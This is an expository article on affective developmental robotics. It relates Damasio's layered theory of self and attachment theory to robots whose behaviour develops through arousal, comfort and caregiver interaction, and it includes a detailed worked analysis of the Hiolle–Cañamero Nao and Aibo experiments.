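# Affective developmental robotics and the emergence of a self through attachment and interaction

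## Damasio's three layers of self, infant attachment and developmental robotics

Affective developmental robotics studies emotional and social development by building robots whose abilities grow through embodied, affect-driven interaction. Such a robot starts with a few internal variables, such as energy or arousal, and a caregiver, who may be a person or a program simulating one. The caregiver's responses change those variables and therefore what the robot learns. Some researchers propose that comfort-seeking, empathy and the distinction between self and other could develop in this way, without a programmer writing them in. They take their method from developmental robotics and much of their account of caregivers from attachment theory, which describes the bond between infants and the people who look after them. The robots can also be compared with the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory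 that the self develops in layers from the regulation of the body.

### Homeostasis, emotion and feeling

A living body has to keep dozens of quantities within narrow limits, including its temperature, blood sugar and blood acidity. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this regulation homeostasis, and any internal quantity that a system acts to keep within a range is a homeostatic variable. A robot's battery charge can be one. Damasio bases his theory of mind on homeostasis. In the course handout *Keyterms, Methods, & Questions*, Tougaw (2013) quotes Damasio's complaint in *Self Comes to Mind* (2010) that scientists had known the essentials of life regulation for more than a century without appreciating what they meant for psychology.

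Damasio also distinguishes emotion from feeling, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. An emotion is a bodily response made up of chemical and neural changes, many of them visible to other people, such as a racing heart, flushed skin or a frightened face. A feeling is the private experience of the body's state during those changes. In *The Feeling of What Happens*, Damasio (1999) added a further step, knowing that one has the feeling, and described it as the obstacle that drew him to the study of consciousness. He thought he could explain reasonably well how the brain sets off an emotion and maps the bodily changes that follow, but not how the organism comes to know about any of this. He concluded that, to know it, the organism needs something like a self.

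### The protoself, the core self and the autobiographical self

Damasio's lowest layer of self is the protoself, a set of continuously updated neural maps of the regulated body. These maps are spread over brainstem nuclei, the hypothalamus and parts of the cortex that register the body's interior. Damasio chose the body as the foundation because it is the one thing the brain never stops mapping. When a person looks up from a page and turns around, the visual system replaces its entire picture twice in a second or two, while the body maps continue to depict the same body. In the 1999 version, the protoself has no perception or knowledge and is not conscious.

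Damasio illustrates what happens next with an oncoming car, but an infant hearing a door slam works as well. Suppose a nine-month-old is playing quietly when a door slams behind her. Her muscles jerk, her heart speeds up, her breath catches and she starts to cry. Together, these reactions are the emotion. The maps that make up her protoself now depict an agitated body instead of a quiet one. On the 1999 account, she is not yet conscious of anything, because her brain has not connected the agitation with the slam.

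Damasio hypothesizes that the core self arises when an object changes the protoself. The object can be anything, such as a face, a melody, a toothache or a memory. The brain maps the organism and the object separately, in what he calls first-order maps, and processing the object alters the maps of the organism. Other brain structures receive signals from both sets of maps and assemble a second-order map, which represents in order the original protoself, the arrival of the object and the changed protoself. Damasio likens the result to a story without words. The core self is its protagonist and exists only as long as the story lasts. Because the maps are about the body, the image they yield is itself a feeling, the feeling of knowing. The second-order structures also signal back to the maps of the object and strengthen them, which sharpens attention. In the infant's case, the bang now stands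 out as the cause of the change in her, and she twists round towards the door.

Core consciousness comes in pulses, one for each object. A pulse starts just before a new object begins to change the protoself and ends when the next object begins to change it. The next pulse starts from the protoself as the previous object left it. A few seconds after the noise, the infant's father picks her up. His face, voice and grip are the new object, and they act on a protoself that is already agitated. Her heart slows and her muscles loosen. If Damasio is right, she now experiences her father as the cause of her relief, through the same mechanism that made her experience the noise as the cause of her upset.

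The autobiographical self needs memory. Damasio holds that the brain's record of an object includes its look and sound, the movements made in perceiving it, and the emotional reaction it caused. Recalling the object brings back some of that reaction and can set off a pulse of core self, just as perceiving it does. As these records accumulate and become linked to one another and to expected events, they give the self a history. The infant has very little of this history. Damasio expected the earliest stage of life to consist of little more than repeated states of core self, and he suggested that the milestones psychologists observe in children may reflect the uneven growth of autobiographical memory. After many bangs and rescues, she might begin to settle at the sound of her father's footsteps, before he arrives, and years later she may be able to say that she was a nervous baby and that her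 father always came.

### What supports the layers, and an objection

Damasio based his argument for the order of the layers mainly on neurological patients. One man had an epileptic seizure during an examination. He stopped in mid-sentence, stared, drank some coffee, touched a vase and walked to the door, all without answering to his name. He was awake and could handle objects, but on Damasio's reading he had lost his sense of self, and he could not access his autobiographical memory, though it was undamaged, until that sense returned. Another patient, Emily, had damage on both sides of the visual cortex and could not recognise her own face. Standing before a mirror, she reasoned, "It must be me because I'm here." She knew that she was failing to recognise something. So an injury can remove specific knowledge without affecting the core self, but a failure of the core self also disrupts the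 layers above it. Damasio also cites a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose brain still responded to familiar faces in the area that processes them, which suggests that a brain can map objects even when there is no self to know them.

These cases are good evidence that wakefulness, perception and self are separable, but weaker evidence for the second-order map. Damasio's best guess was that the superior colliculi, the cingulate cortex, the thalamus and some prefrontal areas produce this map, though he did not know how their contributions combine. The man with the coffee cup also makes it harder to infer a self from a robot's behaviour, because he did several sensible things in a row, apparently without a self.

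Damasio's account also faces a philosophical objection. He distinguishes the self as object, the "material me", from the self as subject, the "I" that knows, and he means to explain both. *Core-self and affective-self* accepts that maps of the whole body could explain why a person takes a certain body to be her own. But that would not automatically explain why she takes an experience to be her own. In full-body illusions, for example, participants feel that a virtual body is theirs, but the experiments never put in doubt who is having the illusion. In the passages that Tougaw reproduces from the 2010 book, Damasio denies that there is a dichotomy and describes the knower as a further layer stacked on the object. The objection still seems to stand, because this describes how the two are related without explaining how the stacking produces a subject.

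### How Damasio's account changed

Damasio kept the names of the layers after 1999 but moved the start of feeling down to the protoself, the lowest layer. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), the protoself produces what he calls primordial feelings. They occur whenever a person is awake, range from pleasure to pain, and are in his words "wordless, unadorned, and connected to nothing but sheer existence". When Time (2010) asked him how emotions help to generate a self, he cited these feelings and said they originate in the brainstem. According to *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he had taken up the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's findings that feelings arise in the brainstem and limbic system, not in the cortex. The 1999 protoself already included the brainstem, but the 2010 account adds that activity at this level is felt before the person encounters any object.

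Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, treat homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being as the events with which consciousness begins. In their account, a self process begins when these feelings combine with images of the surroundings, because the combination gives the organism a perspective, with the felt body as its subject. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, call homeostatic feelings "spontaneously conscious" and distinguish them from emotions. They describe fear as a pattern of homeostatic shifts, such as a faster heartbeat and a greater demand for energy. Damasio's 1999 account separated having a feeling from knowing about it and relied on the core self to supply the knowledge, whereas these recent papers treat the feeling as already known. On the newer view, the startled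 infant would feel awful without any second-order story, and the bang and her father's face would add the point of view.

In his later work, Damasio also argues that the body's physical makeup matters. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of his 2021 book of that name, quotes his prediction that theories relying on the nervous system alone are likely to fail. Singer and Damasio point out that the nerves that report on the body's interior mostly lack myelin, the insulating sheath that lets other nerves fire fast, all-or-nothing signals. In mammals, around 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which links the brain with the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore act on these fibres directly, and their signals can be slow and graded. Singer and Damasio say that body and nervous system "comingle" in such places, and they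 propose that this is how feelings come about. Some of the mechanisms have yet to be confirmed in these nerves, and the step from graded signals to experience is a hypothesis. Singer and Damasio add that current artificial intelligence copies perception, reasoning and language well but is poorly suited to modelling this kind of bodily sensing, although some newer hardware also works with graded signals.

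How a robot compares with Damasio's theory depends a good deal on which version of the theory one uses. The 1999 version describes steps that an engineer can attempt, namely mapping the body, mapping the object, mapping the change and remembering it. The 2024 and 2025 version starts from feeling, and a number labelled "energy" in a program is a homeostatic variable but not obviously a homeostatic feeling.

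### Attachment theory

In Damasio's mechanism, any object that changes the body produces a core self, whether it is a father or a door, so caregivers have no special role. Attachment theory starts from the observation that caregivers matter more to infants than other objects do.

The British psychiatrist and psychoanalyst John Bowlby (1907–90) set out attachment theory in full in *Attachment and Loss*, a trilogy published between 1969 and 1982. He held that evolution equipped infants to form a tie to a caregiver, because infants who stayed close to a protector survived, and that they do not learn this tie as a side effect of being fed. He explained how the tie works using control theory, the engineering of self-correcting systems. Just as a thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls too far below a target temperature, the infant's attachment system acts to keep the caregiver close.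 Alarm, tiredness, illness or too great a distance activates the system, and the infant cries, reaches or crawls after the caregiver. Closeness switches it off, and the infant goes back to playing. The process resembles homeostasis, except that regulation depends partly on another person, who may not respond.

The developmental psychologist Ainsworth extended the theory. Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* lists the four behaviours by which she recognised an attachment figure. The infant uses the figure as a secure base for exploring and as a safe haven when distressed, tries to stay near them, and protests when they separate. In the slammed-door example, the infant uses her father as a safe haven when she clings to him. If she then crawls over to inspect the door, glancing back at him on the way, she is using him as a secure base. Attachment in this sense is a lasting bond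 with a particular individual, so being soothed by whoever is nearby does not count as attachment.

Bowlby also proposed that infants form an internal working model from repeated experience, a set of expectations about whether the caregiver will be available that guides later relationships. An infant whose cries usually bring someone comes to expect help, and so behaves differently from one whose cries bring someone only occasionally.

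Ainsworth devised the Strange Situation to make infants' expectations observable. A caregiver and an infant of about a year enter an unfamiliar room with toys, and a stranger joins them. The caregiver leaves and returns twice. During the separations, the infant spends some minutes with the stranger and a short time alone. The separations are meant to activate the attachment system, and the reunions show how the infant behaves with the caregiver once it is active. A secure infant explores while the caregiver is in the room, may be upset when they leave, and is glad when they return. An avoidant infant shows little emotion when the caregiver leaves and ignores or turns away from them when they return. Ambivalent infants, also called resistant, are often clingy before the first separation and hard to comfort afterwards, and some are angry. Ainsworth's colleague Mary Main later added a disorganised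 class for infants who freeze, show fear or make contradictory movements.

How loudly an infant protests does not show how strong its bond is. Ainsworth suspected that avoidant infants were hiding distress behind their calm, and later measurements of their heart rates showed that distress. The proportions of secure, avoidant and resistant infants also vary from place to place. In a study of 46 pairs in northern Germany, researchers classed 52 per cent of the infants as avoidant and 34 per cent as secure. Among 60 Japanese pairs, all the insecure infants were resistant, possibly because Japanese mothers and babies were so seldom apart. Children with several caregivers can be secure too. Studies that measure attachment again more than fifteen years later find no significant stability in the early pattern. Internal working models are therefore better understood as expectations that keep changing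 than as something fixed in the first year.

Most research on attachment and robots examines the bonds people form with machines, as do the 30 studies that Mitchell and Jeon review. In affective developmental robotics, the robot instead takes the place of the infant.

### Developmental robotics and the terms for empathy

Developmental robotics, also called epigenetic robotics, is the study of how an embodied machine can keep acquiring new skills as a child does, by exploring and interacting with other agents. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested educating a machine like a child, but systematic work began only around the end of the twentieth century. The field is concerned with how a single robot changes over its lifetime, unlike evolutionary robotics, in which populations of robots change over generations.

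Developmental robotics tests a theory of development by building it. The researcher turns a theory that psychologists have stated in words into a program, gives the program a body and a setting, and watches what develops. Much of the benefit comes from writing the program, because the researcher has to make the theory precise. To program "the infant seeks comfort when overwhelmed", for example, the researcher must specify what overwhelms the infant, how much comfort lowers its arousal, and how fast its arousal rises again. The researcher can also run experiments that would be unethical with a child, such as repeating the same development without a caregiver. And a roboticist can read the value of the robot's arousal at every instant, whereas Ainsworth had to guess at the distress behind an infant's calm face.

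If the robot develops the behaviour, such an experiment shows only that the mechanism is enough to produce it in that robot. Infants may develop it in some other way. The interpretation also depends on how much the designer built in at the start, because a robot programmed to approach faces when its arousal is high has not discovered that faces are comforting.

Some robots learn by seeking novelty or progress in learning, while others learn by acting to keep internal quantities such as energy in range. The roboticist Minoru Asada has defined an affective branch of the field, in which emotional development is the central problem. This branch aims at empathy, which differs from emotional contagion. Emotional contagion is taking on another's emotional state without needing to know whose state it is, as when one baby's crying makes other babies cry. Affective empathy, which some authors call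 emotional empathy, is feeling or entering a state like another's. Cognitive empathy is representing another's state without necessarily sharing it. To get beyond contagion, an agent needs a self–other distinction, the capacity to assign a movement, a sensation or an emotion to oneself or to someone else, which connects the work on empathy to the work on the self.

Prescott (2021), in *Robot Self*, identifies which parts of a self an infant has and which a robot might acquire. He writes that newborns already distinguish signals that arise within their bodies from those that come from outside, and that they act to satisfy needs. Children recognise themselves in a mirror by about the age of two, and in their third year they come to understand that other people hold different beliefs. He thinks that robots are well on the way to a minimal or "core" self, if they do not have one already, even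 though most have little sense of their own interior and lack touch-sensitive skin over their whole bodies. By a core self, Prescott means an organisation that marks off, controls and preserves itself, and he stresses that it need not know that it is a self, whereas Damasio's core self is conscious by definition. A robot could therefore have Prescott's core self without having Damasio's, so a claim to have built a "core self" is unclear unless its author specifies which is meant.

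The question is whether affect-driven interaction with a caregiver can produce a self in stages, and whether these robots would show it. Damasio's theory describes the stages but treats the caregiver as one object among many. Attachment theory gives the caregiver a special role, but it describes a bond and a set of expectations without explaining how a self that has them comes to exist. The robots are an attempt to combine the two theories in a machine, where a researcher can check every variable except, perhaps, whether the machine feels anything, which Damasio now puts first.

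## What makes a robot's development affective

In *Towards Artificial Empathy*, Asada (2014) named the field and defined it as the attempt to understand how human emotion develops by building systems in which something similar develops. He also hoped it would lead to humanoid robots that could share emotional states with the people around them. Earlier designers had programmed empathic behaviour into robots one situation at a time, and he thought the results were hard to extend to new situations.

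### Asada's definition and its origins

Asada's definition rests on embodiment and social interaction. Embodiment means that the body limits what an agent can sense and do, and so structures what it can learn. For example, when a foetus touches its own face, it feels the touch in both hand and face, but when it touches the wall of the womb, it feels the touch only in its hand. This difference can help it tell what belongs to its body. Asada gives social interaction even more weight, because caregivers also structure what the infant learns. They exaggerate their speech and movements for the infant and help with an action until the infant can manage it alone.

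Researchers work in a cycle. They turn a hypothesis into a program and simulate whatever they cannot easily build, such as a growing body. They then test the model with real robots, animals or people and revise the hypothesis. *Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (Asada, Hosoda and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated foetus that Kuniyoshi and Sangawa made from 19 body segments and floated in liquid inside an elastic wall. Each muscle had a stretch reflex and its own oscillator, but no predefined circuit coordinated one muscle with another. Coordinated movements emerged anyway, and a newborn version of the model rolled over and made crawling-like motions. Brain imaging and behavioural experiments with people also supply data for the models. In the behavioural experiments, a robot can stand in for a baby and, unlike a baby, behave the same way every time.

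Asada took this cycle almost unchanged from cognitive developmental robotics, which he and three colleagues had proposed in 2001 as a way to design humanoids. The 2009 survey lists empathy as one of many topics, starting with foetal movement and including walking, imitation and joint attention. *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (Asada, Nagai and Ishihara, 2012) made shared emotion a goal in its own right. It compared a doctor who infers a patient's distress and operates calmly with the same doctor struggling to operate on his or her own child. Asada and his colleagues called the inference empathy and the direct sharing sympathy. They thought a machine could already manage the inference by searching a large database of cases, but that sympathy would be harder. They planned for the designer to specify as little as possible and for the robot to learn the rest from its surroundings, including other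 people.

Two years later Asada dropped these definitions as imprecise and unsupported by neuroscience. He now counted the sharing of feelings as a form of empathy and used "sympathy" for a response that need not match the other person's state, so the terms have different meanings in the two papers. He kept the plan but added a proposed sequence in which empathy and the self–other distinction develop together, and he acknowledged that no computational model could yet explain all of it.

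### Cañamero's robots and Feelix Growing

Lola Cañamero has led a European line of research that starts from the broader question of what emotions do for any agent that has to survive in a changing environment. *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (Cañamero, 2019) draws on the psychologist Nico Frijda, who regarded emotions as mechanisms for changing or maintaining an agent's relationship with its surroundings. For example, anger blocks outside influences and fear protects against them. Neither function requires a human body. Asada's group built Affetto, a robot with the realistic face of a one- to two-year-old, whereas Cañamero has worked with Lego vehicles, Sony's robot dog Aibo and the small humanoid Nao.

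Cañamero's method also differs from Asada's. In several studies, her group put a simple robot in an environment it could handle, made the environment harder until the robot failed, and then added one mechanism to see whether the robot recovered. They often judged success by whether the robot survived, whereas Asada's programme tests models against what is known of human development. The two lines of research overlap in Cañamero's work with the developmental psychologists Kim Bard and Jacqueline Nadel on robots that take the infant's place in an attachment relationship. Her model of arousal and comfort is part of that work.

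Cañamero also coordinated Feelix Growing, a European project whose name stands for "feel, interact, express". *EU project to develop emotionally aware robots*, published at the project's launch by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported that it had €2.5 million and would run for three and a half years, until May 2010. Cañamero wanted robots to develop alongside the people they lived with instead of being taught everything. For example, a robot would gradually learn whether a person who burst into tears preferred comfort or solitude. One demonstration robot followed a researcher around as a young animal follows its mother, and learned from the researcher's movements whether to stay close or hang back.

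Much of the publicity concerned robots that recognise human emotions, which a robot could do without any affective state of its own. CORDIS's *Robots in touch with your emotions* states that the robots would seem to understand feelings but could not feel. The formal objectives were closer to Asada's programme, because they included finding out how emotion, expression and interaction start and drive development.

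### Regulation, modulation and display

In these robots, "affect" can mean a regulated variable, such as energy; a modulator, which is a signal that changes how the robot perceives, learns or chooses; or a display that other people can see or hear. The infant startled by the slammed door has all three at once. Her body works to bring her heart rate back down, her attention narrows to the door, and she cries. *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures* describes emotion as grounded in homeostatic regulation and as a modulator of behaviour and cognition. In a robot, a programmer has to add each of the three and can leave any of them out.

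An experiment with Lego robots illustrates the difference between regulation and modulation. Cañamero and her colleague Orlando Avila-García gave a robot two homeostatic variables and an arena with light and dark patches on the floor, each of which replenished one variable. The robot looked for whichever resource it needed more, and it survived easily when alone. When they added a second, identical robot, the two got in each other's way, because a robot had to sit on a patch to use it. Both then tended to "die", meaning that a variable left its permitted range. Sometimes one robot blocked the patch the other needed, and sometimes a robot lingered on the less urgent resource and ran out of the other.

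The researchers left the variables and behaviours unchanged and added a simulated hormone that altered perception. When a robot was in great need and close to death, the hormone made the less relevant patch less noticeable, so the robot often drove past it. When the need was great but death was not close, the hormone made the robot ignore its bump sensors, so it pushed against whatever was in front of it, which might be the rival on the patch. Survival improved greatly, but the hormone could also trap a robot in a corner, where it pushed at the wall until it died. The robots had regulated their variables even without the hormone, so regulation alone had not produced modulation. They also had no display. They could not communicate, and each registered the other only as an obstacle.

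A modulator can be useful even if its level is not a reliable sign of how well the robot is regulating itself. Cañamero's group gave a Nao robot a "pleasure hormone" that made food and water, represented by coloured balls, more attractive. In one condition the hormone rose as the robot met its needs, and in others the researchers held it at a fixed level. In some environments, the robot's variables stayed better regulated with a constant, moderate level than with one that tracked its needs. Where one resource was hard to get, the robot did better if consuming that resource gave extra pleasure, regardless of need.

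Display can occur without regulation or modulation. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) cites the robot Olaf, which learned to move its whole body in an expressive style designed by an animator. The training rewarded the robot for preserving that style within the limits of its hardware, and did not teach it emotional states. A spectator may see a cheerful character, but only the movements are cheerful. The reverse case matters more for interpreting experiments, because a robot with large internal disturbances and no means of showing them would look calm, as avoidant infants do.

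### Kismet, WAMOEBA-2 and a curious robot

Kismet is the best-known robot with all of these features. Cynthia Breazeal built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s as a head with movable eyes, ears and lips, and described it in *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002). It had drives for company, stimulation and rest, and too little or too much stimulation could push a drive out of its comfortable range. Kismet looked sad and sought attention when left alone, and pulled away when someone waved a toy too close. These displays prompted people to adjust what they were doing, which brought the drives back into range. Kismet thus regulated itself partly through a caregiver, as infants do according to attachment theory.

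By Asada's definition, Kismet is affective and social but hardly developmental. Breazeal chose its drives, the conditions that triggered each emotion and the facial expressions for them. The person interacting with Kismet did most of the adapting, and even months of interaction would not have given Kismet a new emotion.

Asada made this objection about WAMOEBA-2, which Shigeki Sugano's group built at Waseda University in Tokyo. The robot monitored its own condition, and a set of hormone-like parameters connected self-preservation to its emotional expressions. Asada and colleagues credited both WAMOEBA-2 and WE-4RII, an expressive humanoid from the same university, with linking emotion to survival. But the designers had specified almost all the behaviour, so "little space is left for robots to learn" to share emotional states with people. Asada and colleagues compared the approach with classical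 artificial intelligence, which relied on hand-written rules.

The comparison seems a little harsh, because WAMOEBA-2's expressions depended on the machine's actual state. The objection is also a matter of degree. In a study that Asada cites as progress, a robot learned to connect a caregiver's facial expressions with its own internal states, but the researchers had taken the space of possible states and the robot's own expressions from psychology. That robot differs from WAMOEBA-2 in that a caregiver taught it something about emotion that its designers had left open.

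Asada's other objection was that WAMOEBA-2 had no motive beyond keeping its bodily state stable, which it did by responding to outside stimuli. If nothing disturbed it, he pointed out, its best action was to sleep, because sleeping used the least energy. Animals, especially people, also explore and play when nothing threatens them. He concluded that an account of emotional development needs intrinsic motivation, a drive to do things for their own sake.

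This objection applies to robots that only minimise disturbance or energy use, not to homeostasis in general. Cañamero's Lego robots would die if they slept, because their variables kept running down and they had to find resources. Kismet's need for stimulation also rose when nothing happened. But Breazeal had built in that need, so her solution to the sleeping problem is open to Asada's criticism of designer-specified emotion.

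In a well-known 2007 experiment on curiosity-driven development, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put an Aibo robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or bat. The robot predicted the results of its actions and preferred the activities in which its predictions were improving fastest, so it turned away from what it had mastered and what it could not learn. Over several hours, it moved from random movements to biting the toy that could be bitten and batting the one that could be batted. A second robot on the mat answered its sounds, but the learner treated this robot as one more thing to predict, since it had no distress to relieve and nobody comforted it.

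That robot is strongly developmental, since nobody specified the order in which it took up its activities. Whether it is affective depends on how one interprets its preference for progress. The preference modulates action and learning, and one could call it interest. But it regulates no bodily need, and no caregiver can change it by offering comfort, so it falls outside affective developmental robotics as Asada defines it. He also noted that researchers on intrinsic motivation mostly assume the drive exists and ask how to formalise it rather than how it develops. Designers build in curiosity too. In 2014, Asada considered curiosity's relationship to empathy still largely unexamined.

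### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Asada still advocates cognitive developmental robotics, whose stated aims are to understand human development and design robots that can live with people. *Minoru Asada*, a profile from the Japanese neuroscience centre CiNet, lists him as vice-president of a professional university in Osaka and a specially appointed professor at Osaka University. Yukie Nagai, his co-author in 2012, has led a laboratory at the University of Tokyo since 2019. According to the Cognitive Developmental Robotics Lab's *Yukie Nagai*, her project on "cognitive feelings", which are meant to mediate between perception and emotion, runs from October 2021 to March 2027 on a total budget of 274 million yen. She also works on assistive technology for people with developmental disorders, so her models are supposed to help people as well as explain them. Cañamero moved to CY Cergy Paris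 University, where she still uses robots as models of affect and works on artificial metabolism and hormonal modulation.

Some newer work studies two equals, with no caregiver. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) simulates two agents that receive sights, sounds and signals from an artificial body. It builds on the theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain learns categories such as anger and uses them to interpret bodily signals. Each agent forms its own categories, and the two then take turns naming what both are attending to. If the speaker's word fits the listener's internal state at least as well as the listener's current word does, the listener adopts it. If it fits half as well, the listener adopts it half the time.

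After this exchange, the agents' emotion categories agreed more closely than they did with no communication or with unselective acceptance, even when the agents' bodies reacted differently to the same events. Most of the alignment was in the words, while the underlying perceptual representations changed less. The experiment shows how two agents could share emotional terms without sharing bodily reactions. It has less to do with need or comfort, because the model uses bodily signals as data to categorise, alongside sight and sound.

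Other researchers want to build better companions. *Beyond Tasks* proposes that a robot's perception and expression of affect should influence the same learned system that produces its other actions, instead of triggering separate scripted animations. Affect would then modulate the robot's behaviour as well as being displayed, though so far this is a research proposal. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) looks back at a robot that Lim and Okuno described in 2015, which had physical states, an artificial counterpart of the insula (a brain region that registers the body's interior) and caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it. The paper calls it a basic version and says that fuller emotional development would require extensive learning, starting from low-level feelings. It adds that robots, unlike children, can build on one another's learning, for instance by starting from a saved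 copy of a model that another robot has trained.

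## Comfort-seeking during exploration

Attachment researchers have mostly studied how infants react to separation and strangers. In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) studied another source of stress, the novelty an infant meets while exploring. They gave a Nao robot two internal variables, arousal and comfort. Arousal rises when the robot meets something it has not yet learned. Comfort rises when a person touches the robot's head or shows it a face, and lowers arousal. When arousal is high, the robot looks for a human. Because they programmed this search, their experiments show only how a caregiver's responses affect the rest of the robot's behaviour, including how long it studies an object and how soon it calls again.

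### From novelty to arousal

The robot stood at a table with coloured rubber cubes and balls on it. It could take up to six steps sideways along the table, which gave it seven views. About every 300 milliseconds, the program picked out the three largest closed outlines in the camera image, measured their area, perimeter, position and colour, and coded the result as a pattern of 350 ones and zeros.

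Two neural networks then tried to learn the pattern. One was a Hopfield network, an associative memory that settles on the stored pattern closest to its input. The other was a Kohonen map, which sorts patterns into categories by shifting the weights of its connections towards each new input. When a scene is unfamiliar, the memory recalls the wrong pattern and the map's weights change a lot. The program averages these two signs of unfamiliarity into a value called stimulation:

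$$\mathrm{Stim}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{Err}(t)+\mathrm{Sur}(t)}{2}$$

$$\mathrm{Err}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}|S_i-P_i|,\qquad \mathrm{Sur}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|w_{ij}(t)-w_{ij}(t-1)|$$

Err, the recall error, is the sum over all *N* components of the differences between the pattern *P* that the robot perceives and the pattern *S* that its memory recalls. Sur is the sum of the changes in the weights *w* of the map's *M* units since the previous step. The program presumably also scales these sums, because otherwise one wrong component out of 350 could push stimulation past the robot's highest threshold.

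Arousal is a running average of stimulation, unless the robot has recently received comfort:

$$\mathrm{Ar}(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\tau_{ar}\,\mathrm{Ar}(t-1)+\mathrm{Stim}(t)}{\tau_{ar}+1} & \text{if } \mathrm{Comf}(t)\le 0.1\\[2ex] \mathrm{Ar}(t-1)-\alpha_{ar}\,\mathrm{Comf}(t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the first two experiments, τ_ar was 5, so the previous level of arousal counted five times as much as the new stimulation. If arousal is 0.3 and the robot moves in front of a scene whose stimulation stays at 0.9, arousal climbs to 0.40, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.61 over the next four steps, which take a little over a second. A momentary flicker in the camera image would barely change arousal.

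Two arousal thresholds determine the robot's behaviour. Below 0.4, the robot steps sideways to find something new. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays where it is and keeps learning the scene. At 0.6 or above, it stops exploring and moves its head in search of a face, and if it finds one it keeps looking at it. The scheme comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who proposed that low arousal makes animals explore and that novelty, complexity and surprise raise arousal. If nobody comes, arousal can still subside slowly as the networks learn the scene and stimulation falls.

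The robot sometimes called because its vision had failed. Hiolle's doctoral thesis, *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), reports that arousal rose when the program extracted odd outlines from the image. If two objects were too close together, a caregiver could move them apart or comfort the robot until it moved on, but the caregiver could not tell from the call what was wrong. Arousal in this model therefore measures how well two networks are processing their input, not the condition of a body, and this difference will matter in any comparison with Damasio's protoself.

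### Comfort and the two profiles

The program calculates comfort from two signals, touch on the head (*C_h*) and a face in view (*F_h*). Each signal is 1 while its sensor is active and then fades.

$$\mathrm{Comf}(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\tau_h\,\mathrm{Comf}(t-1)+C_h(t)+F_h(t)}{\tau_h+1} & \text{if } C_h(t)>0 \text{ or } F_h(t)>0\\[2ex] \beta_h\,\mathrm{Comf}(t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

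The time window τ_h sets how much weight earlier comfort has, so a longer window makes comfort build up more slowly. The trace rate β_h is the fraction of comfort that remains after each step once touch and face are gone. The robot's "needy" and "independent" profiles differ only in these two settings.

The table below shows an example in which a caregiver touches the robot's head and shows it a face for a single step, when comfort is zero and arousal is 0.7. For simplicity, both signals then drop to zero immediately. The last row also assumes that stimulation stays at 0.9 and that arousal cannot fall below zero, although the published equation sets no such limit.

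| | Needy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Time window, τ_h | 3 | 8 |
| Trace rate, β_h | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Comfort after one step of touch and face | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Steps until comfort is 0.1 or less | 5 (1.5 seconds) | 16 (4.8 seconds) |
| Time from the touch to the next call | 3.3 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

At first the needy robot calms down faster. With α_ar at 0.6, its arousal drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in the first step, while the independent robot's drops only to 0.57. But the needy robot's comfort soon runs out, and it calls again in half the time. On the real robot, the touch and face signals faded gradually, so comfort lasted longer than in this example, up to 10 seconds for the independent robot.

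While comfort is above 0.1, the formula for arousal leaves out stimulation. The scene is still just as unfamiliar to the robot, but the unfamiliarity no longer raises its arousal. A caregiver therefore helps the robot learn by ending the search and changing how long the robot stays in front of each scene, not by teaching it about the objects.

### Effects of care on exploration and learning

An earlier version of the model ran on the robot dog Aibo. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* (2012), Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues had the Aibo explore a play mat covered with toys. It perceived the colour at the centre of its camera image, the distance of nearby objects and any touch on its body. It could move only by turning right, so differences between runs could not come from its choice of route.

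One of the experimenters acted as the caregiver. In ten runs he answered every call, and in another ten he stroked the robot a few times at the start and then left it alone. Each run lasted ten minutes. The average recall error was 0.35 with the attentive caregiver and 0.65 with the inattentive one. The Kohonen map's weights also changed slightly less with attentive care, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.64. The researchers reported both differences as statistically significant and concluded that the robot learned the mat better when someone looked after it.

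Their explanation gives less reason to credit comfort itself for the result. When no one answered its call, the Aibo kept moving its head to look for a face. This interrupted its learning and brought parts of the room unrelated to the mat into view, which its networks then had to learn as well. Some of the harm therefore came from the search that the designers had programmed. An Aibo that could not call for help might have learned as much as the comforted one, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers added that they would not have got this result with networks that learn a pattern in one exposure. Hiolle and colleagues also recall earlier Aibo runs in which the robot eventually learned everything around it, whether or not the caregiver was responsive, and then kept turning in search of something new.

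With the Nao, the researchers kept the caregiver constant and varied the robot. A program took the caregiver's place and answered every request by switching on the variables for touch and a face one second after the search began. The researchers ran each profile ten times with a few objects on the table and ten times with many. They published graphs from one representative run of each kind and said the others were very similar, but gave no averages or statistical tests.

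With few objects, both robots reached the far end of the table after about 50 seconds and were back at about 83 seconds. The needy robot asked for comfort, and received it, much more often. Hiolle and colleagues concluded that the two profiles need different styles of care to explore at the same pace. That is plausible, but the program followed the same rule for both robots. The needy one received more care only because it asked for more. To test their conclusion, they would have had to give the needy robot less care than it asked for.

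On the crowded table, the needy robot took 170 seconds to walk through all the positions twice, and the independent robot took 140. The needy robot also called more often than it had with few objects, while the independent one did not. Comfort lasted longer for the independent robot, which kept its arousal low enough for it to move on. The needy robot's arousal stayed longer in the middle range, where the program makes it stand still and learn.

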